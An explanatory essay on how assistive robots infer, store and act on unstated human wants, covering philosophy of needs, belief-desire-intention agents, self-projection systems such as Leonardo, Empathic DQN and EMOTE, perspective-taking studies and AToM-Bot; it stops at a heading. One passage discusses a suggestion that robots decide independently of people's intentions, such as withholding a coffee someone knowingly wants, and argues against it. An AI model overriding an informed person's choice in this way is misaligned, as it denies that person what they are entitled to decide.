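# How a robot can infer, store and act on what people want

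## What does it mean for a robot to act on what people want?

Most robots that work around people wait for instructions. Proactive assistance is the branch of robotics research that aims to build robots that help without an explicit request. Such a robot watches a person, estimates what she wants or needs, and acts on the estimate. The methods come from robotics and machine learning, but the field also draws on philosophy and psychology, because a designer needs some account of what a want is and how anyone learns what another person wants.

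One scene runs through everything that follows. A woman working at a desk reaches for her tea cup without looking away from the screen, lifts it, finds it empty, puts it down and goes on working. A robot in the room has its camera on her, but she says nothing to it. Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) use a version of this scene in *AToM-Bot* to explain why they built a robot that looks for unspoken needs. A person in the middle of a task would rather go without tea than stop to make it, and may not bother to ask even with a robot nearby. They think the robot should have little trouble inferring a need for "something to drink".

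### Needs, wants, preferences and requests

Ding and colleagues say that the person feels like having a cup of tea and then, a few lines later, that the person has a need. This switch is harmless in ordinary talk, but it matters for a robot because a need and a want are different facts and may call for different actions.

A need is something whose absence harms or hinders a person, whether or not she wants it or has noticed its absence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* points out that people often want things they do not need and may not want things they do, as the eating habits of young children show. The entry also separates dispositional needs, which people have in general, from occurrent ones, which are pressing now. Everybody has a dispositional need for water, including someone who has just drunk a litre, so a robot cannot tell from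 that fact alone whether the woman at the desk needs water now.

A want is a person's attitude in favour of some outcome at a given time, whether or not she has voiced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. Typically she will make herself a cup. If she doesn't, she will still feel the urge to, find the thought of tea pleasant, and notice her mind going back to it. A camera can see tea-making but very little of the rest, and someone who makes no tea may still want some. According to the entry, on the most widely held kind of theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about, though a stronger desire can keep that disposition from ever showing. In another of the entry's examples, Janet has no yellow mango and won't go to the shop for one, but she still craves it. So a robot that counted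 only completed actions would miss many wants, while one that treated every reach for a cup as a want would mistake some habits and fidgeting for wants.

A person can want something that she doesn't need, or that she even needs to avoid. McLeod (2011), in *Knowledge of Need*, imagines Al, whose medicine makes him thirsty. His urge to drink doesn't prove that he needs to. A person with a stomach injury may be short of water and long for a drink, yet need to avoid drinking. McLeod also argues that nobody feels a need directly. People feel thirst or breathlessness and infer the need from it, much as a doctor infers an illness from its symptoms. Someone who knows her own condition well may know from habit, without inference, that she needs oxygen, but the medical knowledge behind that habit originally came from inference, her own or someone else's. If McLeod is right, a robot that estimates whether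 a person is short of water is making the kind of inference she would have to make herself, but from worse evidence. Wants may be harder for the robot, which has to infer from signs what she may simply know, such as that she would like tea.

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another in given circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes preferring, which always concerns two items, from desiring, which concerns one. The woman may prefer green tea to black all year round and want neither now. The definition includes circumstances because they can reverse the ranking. In the entry's example, whether somebody prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to keep warm or to build a shelter.

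A request is what a person asks for. The robot can observe a request directly, unlike needs, wants or preferences, but the request may match none of them. For example, people sometimes say yes to tea out of politeness.

### What a request leaves out

In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) argue that the obvious design, in which a robot waits for requests and carries them out, does not scale because people must instruct every action. It takes work to notice each small job, decide that the robot should do it and say so. They cite user research in which people would rather a robot learned their habits by observation than received constant instruction. They also describe the ideal domestic helper as someone who spots what needs doing and does it unasked, but they base this on research about nannies and au pairs in Swedish families. People may not value the same behaviour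 in a machine with a camera.

Even when people ask for something, they keep the request short. Someone who asks "Could you bring me some tea?" doesn't say which tea, which cup, whether she takes milk, or that the cup should not go next to the laptop, because a person who knew her would not need to be told. Patel and Chernova give the example of a morning coffee with cream and sugar. A system that waits to see what the user is doing before it helps cannot anticipate the cream and sugar until she has added them herself.

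They sort robots by how much the robot has to work out for itself. In reactive assistance, the robot is given both the person's goal and her exact way of pursuing it, which they think is realistic only in rigid settings such as industrial manufacturing. In collaborative assistance, it is given the goal and must work out how she likes to pursue it. In unprompted assistance, it is given neither and must infer them from the current state of the room and what people there have done before. The tea cup is an example of unprompted assistance, because she has given the robot no goal and a robot that only follows instructions would do nothing.

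### Fred and the diamond

A clear and complete request can still mislead if the person making it has a fact wrong. The standard example comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an essay about what a very powerful artificial intelligence ought to aim at. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the helper knows the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of A his "decision" and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred may be said to want B.

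Handing over box A gives Fred what he asked for but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky describes the problem in several ways. Fred will be disappointed when he opens the box. He will predictably regret his choice. He wanted the box with the diamond in it, and only guessed that it was A. He would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was. In the story, all of these descriptions favor box B, but in other cases they can disagree. Suppose Fred puts box A on a shelf and never opens it. He feels no disappointment or regret, but he still doesn't have what he wanted. Designers who scored a robot on how satisfied people look would count this as a success.

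Once the helper knows what Fred wants, it also has to decide what to do. Yudkowsky's list of options includes telling him where the diamond is, opening both boxes so he can look, handing him B, destroying A with a flamethrower, quietly moving the diamond into A, and letting him make the mistake and learn from it. Moving the diamond gives Fred both the box he asked for and the diamond he wants, but it doesn't make him any better at guessing.

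A woman asks a robot for the blue tin, believing that it holds green tea, but a colleague has refilled it with coffee. The robot could correct her in one sentence, and she would agree at once. Yudkowsky calls this a short distance between what a person decides and what she would want if she knew more. He warns that someone helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people guess badly at what others would want and are too fond of interfering for someone's own good. If the friend says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", the helper should accept that. Yudkowsky wrote this rule for people dealing with people and expected different precautions to apply to very powerful machines, but a robot that fetches tea is much more like a human helper than like one of those machines.

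Some recent robotics work leans the other way. *ProAct* (2026), which presents a benchmark for systems that respond without a prompt, observes that earlier approaches often assume the robot's intentions match the person's. It suggests that robots should decide more independently, since a person's own intentions may be poor ones. This is harmless in the case of the blue tin. But suppose she wants a fourth coffee at nine in the evening and knows what it will do to her sleep. She isn't missing any facts, so a robot that withheld the coffee would be putting its estimate of her need above what she wants. Philosophers have long objected to this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports James Griffin's example of scholars who must choose between a library extension and exercise equipment. The equipment can count as a need and the library extension is only something they want, yet it would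 be odd to insist on the equipment when they value the extension more. Yudkowsky's limit sensibly has the robot correct her about the tin and bring her the coffee.

### From watching to acting

A robot takes four steps before it replaces a person's empty cup with a fresh one. It observes the person, infers a want, stores or discards the inferred want, and adopts a goal.

Ding and colleagues built a system that extracts a person's facial expression, gaze, head direction, gesture and posture from a single colour-and-depth image, along with the location, lighting and objects within reach.

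To get from there to a want, the robot needs something like theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and feelings to others and to predict their behaviour from them. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) traces its systematic study to Premack and Woodruff's 1978 work on primates, and then to Wimmer and Perner's 1983 false-belief task, which tests whether children understand that another person can believe something untrue. The tea cup example also involves a false belief, because her reach makes sense only if she thought there was tea left. If the robot assumed she knew the cup was empty, as its own records showed, it would have to conclude that she wanted to hold an empty cup. The robot architecture in *Some essential skills and their combination in an architecture* (2016) avoids this by keeping a separate estimate of each person's beliefs. For each intention she might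 have, it computes what a rational agent with those beliefs would do, and can then compare the results with what she did.

The robot also has to judge how much the tea matters to her. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action according to how good it is for an agent. Patel and Chernova use something similar, *v*(*g*, *s*, *h*), which is the value of a goal *g* given the state of the surroundings *s* and a hidden state *h* that includes such things as hunger and fatigue. A cooked meal is therefore worth more to a hungry person. People in their model seek the most value at the least cost.

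Suppose, with invented numbers, that tea is worth 5 to her, and the effort and lost concentration of getting up to make it count as a loss of 8. She stays put, although she wants tea. If the robot brings a cup and the interruption is a loss of 1, she is 4 better off than she would have been with no robot in the room. Patel and Chernova measure help by this comparison. (They note that researchers often set the robot's own costs to zero.) If instead she reached from habit and has had enough tea, the cup is worth 0 to her and the same delivery leaves her 1 worse off. The two cases can look identical on camera, but they differ in *h*, which the robot cannot observe.

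A robot can store what people want in a knowledge base, a collection of statements that a machine can query and draw inferences from. Suppose a knowledge base holds the statements that a person prefers green tea to black, that sencha is a green tea and that Assam is a black one. A query about which tin to open for her returns sencha, although nobody entered that she prefers it. The entry about green and black tea is a preference record, a single stored statement of something a person prefers. "She wants tea" would make a poor entry because it may be true at ten past three and false by four. A month of observing her afternoons might justify a record that she likes tea around three, provided that she has a settled preference, which is itself in dispute.

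Published schemes tend to cover only part of this route. Ding and colleagues go from observation to the person's inner state, then to a need, and then to a task that the robot's body can manage. Their process doesn't store anything about the person. Their test conditions didn't require it, because they assumed that the need shows in a single frame, that the means of meeting it are in view, and that both are common enough to require no information about the individual. A robot deciding whether to add milk to someone's tea would need such information. *Preference*, an older outline published in 2012 by pedrochaves, Grognor and Vladimir_Nesov as a wiki page on the forum LessWrong, lists acquiring preferences from a user, modelling them mathematically, representing them in a symbolic language and reasoning over the result. It ends with new insights drawn from the data and has no step for acting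 on them.

### A record of a want and a goal of serving it

That last step, from an inferred want to a goal, is easy to overlook because a person who likes her colleague infers the want and adopts the goal almost at once. In a machine, the inferred want and the goal are separate items. Many software agents follow the belief-desire-intention design, which separates what the agent takes to be true from what it is trying to bring about. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) explains that an agent's beliefs may be about other agents and may be inaccurate. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) represents such a robot as a set of possible states, a set of beliefs *B*, a set of goals *G* and a library of plans. The robot would store "She wants tea" in *B*, and "She has tea" could become a goal in *G*. The robot takes up a plan when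 an event matches the plan's trigger and the robot's beliefs satisfy the plan's conditions. If no designer has written a plan that the belief about tea can trigger, the belief stays in *B* and the robot does nothing.

Philosophers explain the same difference by what should change when mind and world disagree. According to PhilPapers' *desire and motivation*, beliefs function to fit the world, while desires function to make the world fit them. If the woman says that she doesn't want tea after all, the robot should correct its belief that she does. If the robot has the goal that she should have tea, and she has none, it should bring her some rather than change the goal.

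Machines with the same record can also behave quite differently. A vending machine might use "she wants tea" to raise its price, and a research camera might only log it. An adopted goal is one that a machine pursues because it has inferred that a person wants or needs something. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) gives a usable test for adoption, which is whether the agent shapes its future behaviour in accordance with the goal it has discovered. If the kettle is empty, a robot with the goal fills it, while a robot with only the record has no reason to. It is a separate question whether knowing what she wants could ever by itself give a machine a motive to help her. Patel and Chernova settle this by stipulation, assuming that their robot gets no value of its own from a finished task and defining its aim as the value the person gains minus the costs to both of them.

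## Can a machine find out what someone wants by imagining itself in their place?

Before a robot can adopt the goal of bringing tea to the woman at the desk, it has to conclude that she wants tea. It can do this without any information about her in particular, by imagining that it is sitting where she sits, reaching for the cup and finding it empty, and working out what it would want next. This method is called self-projection, and it means estimating another's mental state by running one's own decision-making process as if in their position. Roboticists have been building versions of it since the early 2000s, and psychologists have tested how well it works for people.

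### Simulation theory and theory theory

The idea comes from a dispute about how people understand each other. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) sets out the two positions for roboticists. According to theory theory, people rely on innate or learned rules, which philosophers sometimes call folk psychology. One such rule might be that people who find their cup empty usually want it filled. The rules count as a theory because people use them to explain and predict behaviour. According to simulation theory, people imagine themselves in the other person's position and use their own response as the prediction, without consulting rules about minds.

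A designer who follows theory theory has to write the rules and their exceptions or have the machine learn them. For example, a person won't want tea if she is about to leave, or if it is late and caffeine keeps her up. A simulating robot can handle some of these exceptions without separate rules, because it takes the same things into account in her decisions as in its own. But it has to keep what only it knows, such as that the cup is empty, out of the simulation. It also needs machinery that resembles hers. People can draw on their own experience of thirst when they imagine finding an empty cup, but the closest experience a robot has is running low on battery.

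Winfield builds on simulation theory because engineers already have good software for simulating robots, and he claims no philosophical preference for it. Engineers can put a simulator inside a robot and let it try out each possible action in simulation before taking one. He describes two ways to include other agents. The robot can predict them with a simple rule, such as assuming they will keep moving in the same direction at the same speed unless something blocks them. This hybrid uses simulation for the robot itself and theory for everyone else. Or the robot can run its whole simulator again for the other agent, as if that agent were another robot of the same kind.

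The simple rule worked well in a corridor where one robot had to get past five others that wandered about without predicting anything. The robot with the simulator had a slightly longer journey, but the chance that another robot would come too close fell to zero. Winfield's group then sent two robots with simulators towards each other. They passed without trouble in four runs out of five. In the other run, each predicted that the other would go straight on, so both turned into each other's path at the same moment and dodged about before getting past. The rule therefore suits encounters with people who aren't predicting what others will do, such as someone staring at a phone, but it can fail when the other person is making predictions too.

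### Leonardo

Breazeal, Gray and Berlin (2009), in *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots*, describe a much more ambitious simulating robot, Leonardo. It is a furry-looking research robot with 65 degrees of freedom, or independent ways for its parts to move. Its design grew out of Gray's (2004) master's thesis, *Goal and action inference for helpful robots using self as simulator*, which started from the idea that being able to perform an action makes it easier to recognise when someone else performs it.

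Leonardo's software runs in two modes. In generation mode it forms the robot's own beliefs, picks goals and moves the body. In simulation mode the same software runs on an estimate of the human partner's situation. Both modes produce beliefs and goals in the same format, so the robot can directly compare its own with the partner's.

The simulation begins with what the partner can see. Leonardo takes its own sensor readings, throws out everything that lies outside a cone extending from the partner's head or behind an obstacle, and recalculates the remaining positions relative to the partner. If *O* is the set of the robot's observations, the partner's set is

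*O*′ = { *P*(*o*) : *o* in *O* and *V*(*o*) = 1 },

where *V*(*o*) is 1 if the partner can see the thing observed and *P* converts its position to the partner's point of view.

Leonardo then feeds *O*′ into a second copy of its own belief system, which groups observations into objects and remembers where each object was when it last received data about it. This memory allows the second copy to hold false beliefs. Suppose the partner leaves the room and someone swaps the snacks in two boxes and shuts the lids. The second copy receives no data while she is away. When she comes back, it registers that the lids are shut but still records the snacks in their old places, where she presumably believes they are. Breazeal and colleagues considered the simpler option of marking each object as visible or invisible to her, but this would have kept no record of what she saw before.

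To recognise movements, the robot converts the position of its partner's body into the matching position of its own body and looks for the closest match among the movements it can make. It learns the conversion from a short game in which the partner copies its poses. A reaching movement could have many purposes, so the robot also looks for a suitable object that is near the partner's hand and that the partner can see.

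Finally, Leonardo works out what the movement is for. It stores its tasks as schemas, each of which links the conditions for an action, the action and its expected result. To get cookies from a locked box, the robot works backwards from the goal. It needs a clear path to the cookies, so the box must be open, so it must undo the lock. To interpret a partner's movement, it follows the same chain forwards and fills in the details from the partner's beliefs. If her hand is near the lock on box A, the robot infers that she is unlocking the box. Since she believes that box A holds cookies, it infers that she wants cookies. It stops making these inferences as soon as there is more than one possible next step. It then plans how to help, using its own belief that the cookies are in box B.

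Leonardo imagines what its partner sees and believes, but it infers what she wants from her hand movement and a list of tasks its designers supplied. It never works out whether it would like a cookie itself. It would probably interpret the reach for the tea cup correctly, because its copy of her beliefs would have tea in the cup and the reach would match the first step of drinking. But if the list also included washing up, Leonardo would conclude only that she wanted to pick up the cup.

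Breazeal and colleagues tested the robot and 20 people on tasks adapted from the false-belief test. Each participant watched a partner, who was working for the experimenters, try to open a locked box, and could help in any way except by talking. The participant had a packet of cookies and a bag of chips within reach and could hand over one. The partner tried the combinations in order from zero and took 30 to 45 seconds to reach the right one, which gave the participant time to think.

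| What had happened | Gave the right snack (of 20 people) | Gave the wrong snack |
|---|---|---|
| The snacks stayed where the partner had seen them | 16 | 2 |
| Someone swapped them while the partner was out | 14 | 3 |
| Someone swapped them, and the partner went for a third box with a key in it | 13 | 0 |
| Two partners, and this one had missed the swap | 14 | 0 |
| Two partners, and this one had seen the swap | 13 | 4 |

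Most of the others helped by gesturing or did nothing. With the third box, five people pointed to the right box, lock or key, which helped almost as much as handing over the chips. The last two rows are a good test because both partners tried to open the same box, one hoping for cookies and the other for chips.

Leonardo can't pick up a snack, so it had a control panel that could open either of two small boxes near its partner. It opened the right one in all five situations. When the researchers took the panel away, Leonardo pointed to the right box or key in the three situations where its partner was taking the wrong approach, and did nothing in the other two. The researchers were surprised that people found the tasks so hard.

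This doesn't mean Leonardo is better than an MIT student at inferring what people think and want. Several participants said they had trouble remembering where the snacks were and who had seen what. Leonardo doesn't forget, and it had ten motion-capture cameras that tracked reflective markers on the boxes, the snacks and the partner's headband and gloves to the nearest millimetre. The researchers also report one outcome for each situation instead of a success rate over many attempts. More importantly, there were only two things anyone could want. The robot kept track of beliefs well, but a woman at a desk might want many things, and these tasks don't show how it would choose among them.

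In a second study, a teacher put pegs in the holes of every block she could see, but a barrier hid from her a blue block that the learner could see. The learner could conclude either that all the holes should be filled or that all but the blue one should. Twenty people watched a live teacher, and 21 saw only pictures of the finished arrangement. With the live teacher, six people picked a rule that made sense from her viewpoint and one picked a rule based on the learner's own view. With pictures, one person picked a rule from the teacher's viewpoint and twelve picked one from the learner's. A simulated Leonardo did the same tasks with its perspective-taking switched on and then off, and each time it favoured the rule most popular with people in the matching group.

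That agreement is impressive because the team built the software before running the study. But in the peg task with a live teacher, only 6 of 20 people chose the most popular rule, and 13 others came up with various rules that fit neither description. The evidence is better in a task about which blocks belonged to the teacher, where 16 of 20 people took her perspective when she was present, compared with 7 of 21 who were shown pictures. However, one group answered by arranging blocks and the other by choosing an image, so the teacher's presence may not explain the whole difference.

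### Swapping places with a cat

Leonardo takes its partner's viewpoint but not her likes and dislikes. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019), the machine also projects its own values onto others. The program uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts well afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a factor less than 1. An ordinary DQN doesn't account for others unless the designer includes them in the reward, so a cleaning robot rewarded only for clean floors has no reason to avoid hitting the cat.

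Bussmann and colleagues took their inspiration from the golden rule, that you should treat others as you would like them to treat you. Their Empathic DQN learns in five steps:

1. The robot acts, receives a reward *r* and arrives in a new state *s*′.
2. It updates its ordinary value function towards *y* = *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), its reward now plus the discounted value of its best next action.
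3. It constructs an imaginary state *s*′(swap), in which it stands where the other agent is and the other agent stands where it is.
4. It values the imaginary state with its own value function, as γ max *Q*(*s*′(swap), *a*′).
5. It mixes the two values and trains a second network towards the result. This second network chooses the robot's actions.

With λ for the selfishness weight (Bussmann and colleagues write β), the mixture is

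*y*(emp) = λ*y* + (1 − λ) γ max *Q*(*s*′(swap), *a*′).

This is an ordinary DQN when λ = 1, while at λ = 0 the robot gives weight only to its estimate of the other agent's prospects. The other agent's half of the formula has no *r* because the robot never observes the other agent's reward.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that γ is 0.9 and the robot can either push past the cat or wait for it to move. If it pushes past, it gets a reward of 1 and its best next action is worth 8, so *y* = 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. In the cat's place, the robot's future would be worth only 2, or 1.8 after discounting. With λ = 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 5.0. If the robot waits, it also gets a reward of 1, and its next action and the cat's position are each worth 7. This gives 7.3 for itself, 6.3 for the cat and a target of 6.8, so the robot waits. A fully selfish robot (λ = 1) pushes past because 8.2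 is higher than 7.3. In this example, the robot waits as long as λ is below 5/6, which means giving its own value less than five times the weight of the cat's.

The first experiment put a robot and a randomly wandering cat on a grid. The robot earned 1 point for every step it survived, up to 500 steps. When the two collided, whichever had been above or to the right harmed the other. A harmed cat disappeared, which made the robot safer because nothing else on the grid could hurt it, so selfish robots harmed more cats and survived longer. Robots with lower λ learned more slowly but eventually found ways to survive without harming the cat. Training an ordinary DQN with a 100-point penalty for harming the cat also reduced the harm, but Empathic DQN has the advantage that nobody had to think of the penalty beforehand.

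The robot could learn that collisions are harmful only because the cat could hurt it. A robot that nothing could damage would have no bad experience to project onto others, so it would not recognize that a collision could harm anyone.

In the second experiment, a robot and a simulated human collected nine batteries. The first battery each of them picked up was worth 1 point to them, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. Bussmann and colleagues measured fairness as twice the smaller total divided by the sum of both totals, so an even split scores 1. If the robot takes six batteries and the human three, they get 4.5 and 2.7 points, and the fairness score is 5.4 / 7.2 = 0.75. The results were fairest at λ = 0.5. More selfish robots hoarded batteries, while at λ = 0.25 the robot ended up with fewer than the human.

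The programmers made the simulated human in this experiment move at random and value batteries exactly as the robot does. The experiment therefore shows that the mixture works when tastes match, but not what happens when they differ. If the robot beside the desk put itself in the woman's chair, its value function might rank the power socket as the best thing in reach. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall, which does nothing for a cat, and that two people may disagree over whether a food is delicious or disgusting. They think that physical harm may carry over between agents much better than tastes do. Their robot also gets the swapped state from hand-written code that has access to the cat's location even when the robot can't see the cat.

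### Chocolate for liquorice

In *EMOTE*, Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues (2023) drop the assumption of identical tastes. In their example, someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice watches another person enjoy liquorice. She would misjudge his experience if she imagined eating the liquorice herself, because she would hate it, but she can understand how much he is enjoying it if she imagines that he is eating chocolate.

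EMOTE does this with a neural network called the Imagination Network. It takes the other agent's state, *s*, and produces an altered version, *s*(e), called the empathetic state. In the altered state, the learning agent, following its own values, has to choose the same action the other agent took in the original. Suppose the learner collects green pellets and sees another agent go left towards a red pellet instead of down towards a green one. In the same position, the learner would have gone down. If the network swaps the colours of the two pellets, the learner would go left too. The learner then applies its own value function to the altered state to estimate how much the other agent values going left.

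There are usually many ways to alter a state so that the actions match, so the training also penalises changes. The network minimises

(1 − δ) × (mismatch between actions) + δ × (difference between *s* and *s*(e)).

The mismatch is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner would choose the observed action. Suppose the observed action is left, and the learner values left at 1 and down at 3. Senadeera and colleagues turn values into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives left a probability of 0.12 and a mismatch of 2.13. With the colours swapped, left has a probability of 0.88 and the mismatch is 0.13. If the swap counts as a difference of 1 and δ is 0.5, the loss is 1.06 for leaving the picture alone and 0.56 for swapping the colours, so the network learns to swap. As δ approaches 1, the network stops changing the picture, and the learner again treats everyone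 as sharing its preferences.

The researchers tested EMOTE in four small games. In two, the learner could open a door for the other agent, losing 1 point and gaining nothing. In the other two, it could earn points by harming the other agent. They compared EMOTE with a purely selfish learner and with Sympathy, their earlier system for considerate agents. The EMOTE learners opened the door about as often as the Sympathy learners or more often, and did less harm than either the Sympathy or the selfish learners. Versions that used a correct swap written by a programmer did even less harm, so the network hadn't learned the swap perfectly.

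People can also check the altered states by looking at them. In most, the other agent's pellets had taken the colour of the learner's own, and the learner's pellets had turned into floor, which is correct because the other agent had no use for them. In one game, though, the network sometimes turned the door button into one of the learner's pellets, even though the other agent couldn't use the button. That agent was heading for the door just behind the button, and the network wrongly treated the button as what the agent wanted.

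For this flexibility, EMOTE needs a record of what the other agent did in each state, and the other agent must follow a fixed policy and have the same possible actions as the learner. It also needs a new network for each additional agent. Much of its information therefore comes from observed behaviour rather than imagination, though self-projection still sets the scale of the other agent's rewards. EMOTE assumes that the liquorice lover enjoys liquorice about as much as the learner enjoys chocolate. Senadeera and colleagues count this as an advantage because it lets them add the two agents' rewards together. But nothing in the other agent's behaviour confirms the assumption, since a person who mildly likes liquorice and one who adores it may both choose the same sweet.

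### The child in the vat

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, take another approach to the problem of differing tastes. They base their experiments on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. Their robot earns 1 point for reaching a goal square, loses 0.01 for every step, and gets nothing for saving anybody. If it used Empathic DQN, it would judge the child's position by the child's chances of reaching the goal square, even though the child may not care about getting there.

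So the robot learns a set of extra value functions, *Q*₁ to *Q*ₙ, alongside the one for its task. Each uses a different reward function made of random numbers between 0 and 1, and the robot updates all of them from the same real experience. One might reward standing in a corner and another standing by a wall. A position's average value across many of these functions is high if an agent can reach many places from it. The inside of a vat has a low average value, and the robot can learn this from its own experience because once it walks into a vat, it stays there until the episode ends.

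For each action the robot computes an empathy term,

*R*(emp) = average over *i* of [ *Q*ᵢ(*s*(other), *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*(other), do nothing) ].

The empathy term measures how much better or worse off the other agent would be than if the robot had done nothing. A similar term, computed from the robot's own state, penalises actions that reduce the imagined values, so that the robot won't break vats for no reason. The robot adds the weighted empathy term to its task reward and subtracts the weighted penalty.

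When one child was in a vat away from the shortest route, a robot trained on the task reward alone rescued the child in none of the last 100 training episodes, while Tong and colleagues' full system did so in 99.8% of them. When an empty vat stood on the route, the task-only robot left 3.8% of vats standing and the full system left 99.2%. In the hardest layout, the full system took a longer route to smash the occupied vat from above, because smashing it from the side would also have broken an empty one. It was less reliable at avoiding damage than at rescuing people. In another layout with nobody to save, it left only two thirds of the vats standing, compared with half for the task-only robot. Tong and colleagues also ran Empathic DQN, which rescued people mainly when they were near its route anyway.

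Random rewards remove the robot's own tastes from the calculation without adding the other agent's, so they measure something closer to a need. Being stuck in a vat is bad for almost anyone, whatever they are trying to do, but being without tea hardly limits where a person can go. Averaging over random rewards also can't show that someone prefers green tea to black.

### How well do people do it?

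All of these systems are built on the assumption that imagining oneself in someone's place is a good way to learn about their mind. Most people think so too. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) described tests of social understanding to 336 online workers and asked who would do better, people told to take the other person's perspective or people given no instructions. About 68% chose the perspective takers.

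They then ran 25 experiments to find out. In the first 15, a total of 1,476 people took tests such as naming the emotion in a photographed face, telling real smiles from fake ones and detecting lies. Some received instructions to imagine that they were the other person, much as a programmer might prompt a language model to consider how someone feels. These participants reported trying harder to see the other person's perspective, so they had apparently followed the instructions, but they did slightly worse than the people who had received none. The pooled difference was *d* = −0.26, about a quarter of a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.40 to −0.12. Most of the individual comparisons showed no significant difference, and on the fake-smile test, perspective taking lowered scores in one experiment and raised them in the next. Perspective taking had no consistent benefit,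 though the results are too mixed to conclude that it does harm.

Knowing whether someone wants tea is more like the task in the next nine experiments than like recognising a fake smile. Romantic partners, friends, spouses and newly introduced strangers predicted one another's attitudes and preferences, including which activities a spouse would like. Perspective taking didn't reliably help them either.

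Eyal and colleagues explain this by distinguishing being less egocentric from being more accurate. Perspective taking does make people rely less on their own view, but this helps only if that view was misleading and they have something better to replace it with. They cite a 1987 study by Hoch in which married couples would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately if they had given their own. A husband who likes green tea and thinks hard about how his wife differs from him may bring her black tea when she would also have preferred green. For machines too, straight projection, as in Empathic DQN, works to the extent that the two parties are alike, and correcting it requires information about how they differ.

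People in the experiments who were given no instructions may have been imagining the other person's position anyway, so the results show what extra effort adds, and a machine that never does this by default might gain more. Imagination also seems well suited to setting aside knowledge that the other person lacks. Eyal and colleagues gave some participants a story about Vicki, whose sister moves her violin while Vicki is outside, and asked where Vicki would look first. To answer correctly, participants had to set aside what they knew and Vicki didn't. Eyal and colleagues left this test out of their accuracy results because anyone who becomes less egocentric automatically scores better on it. The test is nearly the same problem as the swapped snacks, which Leonardo solved by keeping track of what its partner had seen. A robot can work out a good deal about what the woman knows from where she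 was looking, but it can't work out her taste in tea that way.

When a patient is too ill to speak, doctors depend on a relative to predict what the patient would want. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and the surrogates predicted their answers correctly 68% of the time. The surrogates were mostly close relatives who had the same kind of body as the patient and had often shared decades of life with them, so a robot that has spent a month in somebody's office would probably do worse.

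In the last of their 25 experiments, Eyal and colleagues found that participants predicted another person's views more accurately after learning them in conversation, but not after only taking that person's perspective. Two of the researchers later wrote a review, *Through a looking glass, darkly* (Epley and Eyal, 2019). They expect perspective taking to improve accuracy only in very specific circumstances and recommend getting the other person's view directly. They add that people mostly cannot tell whether the method they are using is a good one, so confidence in a guess does not show that it is correct.

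Asking isn't infallible. In the review of surrogates, those who had previously discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who hadn't. This is probably because a general talk about illness, perhaps years earlier, may never have covered the particular treatment. A robot can ask about the specific choice at hand, such as whether someone wants a cup of tea this afternoon. Even a very short exchange can give a robot information that a simulation can't. In some of Winfield's experiments, a robot that predicted another was heading into danger called out a warning. If the other robot replied that it had understood, the first robot changed its model of the other from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and stopped trying to block its way.

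## Can vision and language models recognise needs nobody has stated?

A robot that puts itself in someone's place can consult only its own values, and it has never experienced needs such as thirst. Vision-language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous numbers of pictures and texts, offer a way round this. People have written so much about being tired, cold or thirsty that such a model can often name a likely need from a photograph. Ding and colleagues built AToM-Bot around one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-4V. "AToM" stands for affective theory of mind, which deals with what another person feels, whereas Leonardo kept track of what its partner believed.

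### From a photograph to a bottle of water

One of AToM-Bot's test pictures shows a person eating with chopsticks, one hand near the mouth. After listing what it can see, the model describes the person's mental state (emotion, attention, desire and intention) and physical state (the five senses, balance, body position and internal feelings such as hunger). For this picture, it listed the emotion as "discomfort" and inferred that the food might be too spicy or too hot and that the person needed relief.

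The model then looks for a task that would meet the need and that the robot can do. AToM-Bot has a mobile base, one arm and a single gripper, so it can fetch things and switch on a light but can't use a massage gun on anyone. Here the task was to put a bottle of water within reach. A second prompt turned this into steps, which were to go to the bottle and then move it to the person.

Without the list of mental and physical states, the similarity between the needs the model identified and those people named for the same pictures fell from 72.8% to 46.4%. But the list also leads the model to fill in details that a photograph can't show, and it repeatedly described rooms as quiet and comfortably warm.

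The prompt also instructs the model to examine the difficulty the person faces and return six needs with six solutions, so the model can't answer that nothing is wrong. It would have to list six needs even if the woman at the desk had put down her cup because she had drunk enough tea. For somebody clutching their stomach, it suggested an antacid, a heating pad and water, which are all sensible. It also suggested playing an audiobook and opening a notebook in case the person wanted to write down symptoms.

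To carry out a task, the robot locates the object, finds the most similar-looking object in its recorded demonstrations, lines itself up and repeats the recorded movement. It succeeded in 111 of 160 attempts. It had trouble with tasks that require precision, such as turning on a light, and tasks that involve soft objects, such as covering someone with a blanket. Some plans also contained mistakes. For a worker with a sore neck, the plan had the robot go to a neck massager but then bring a chair.

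### What the onlookers could judge

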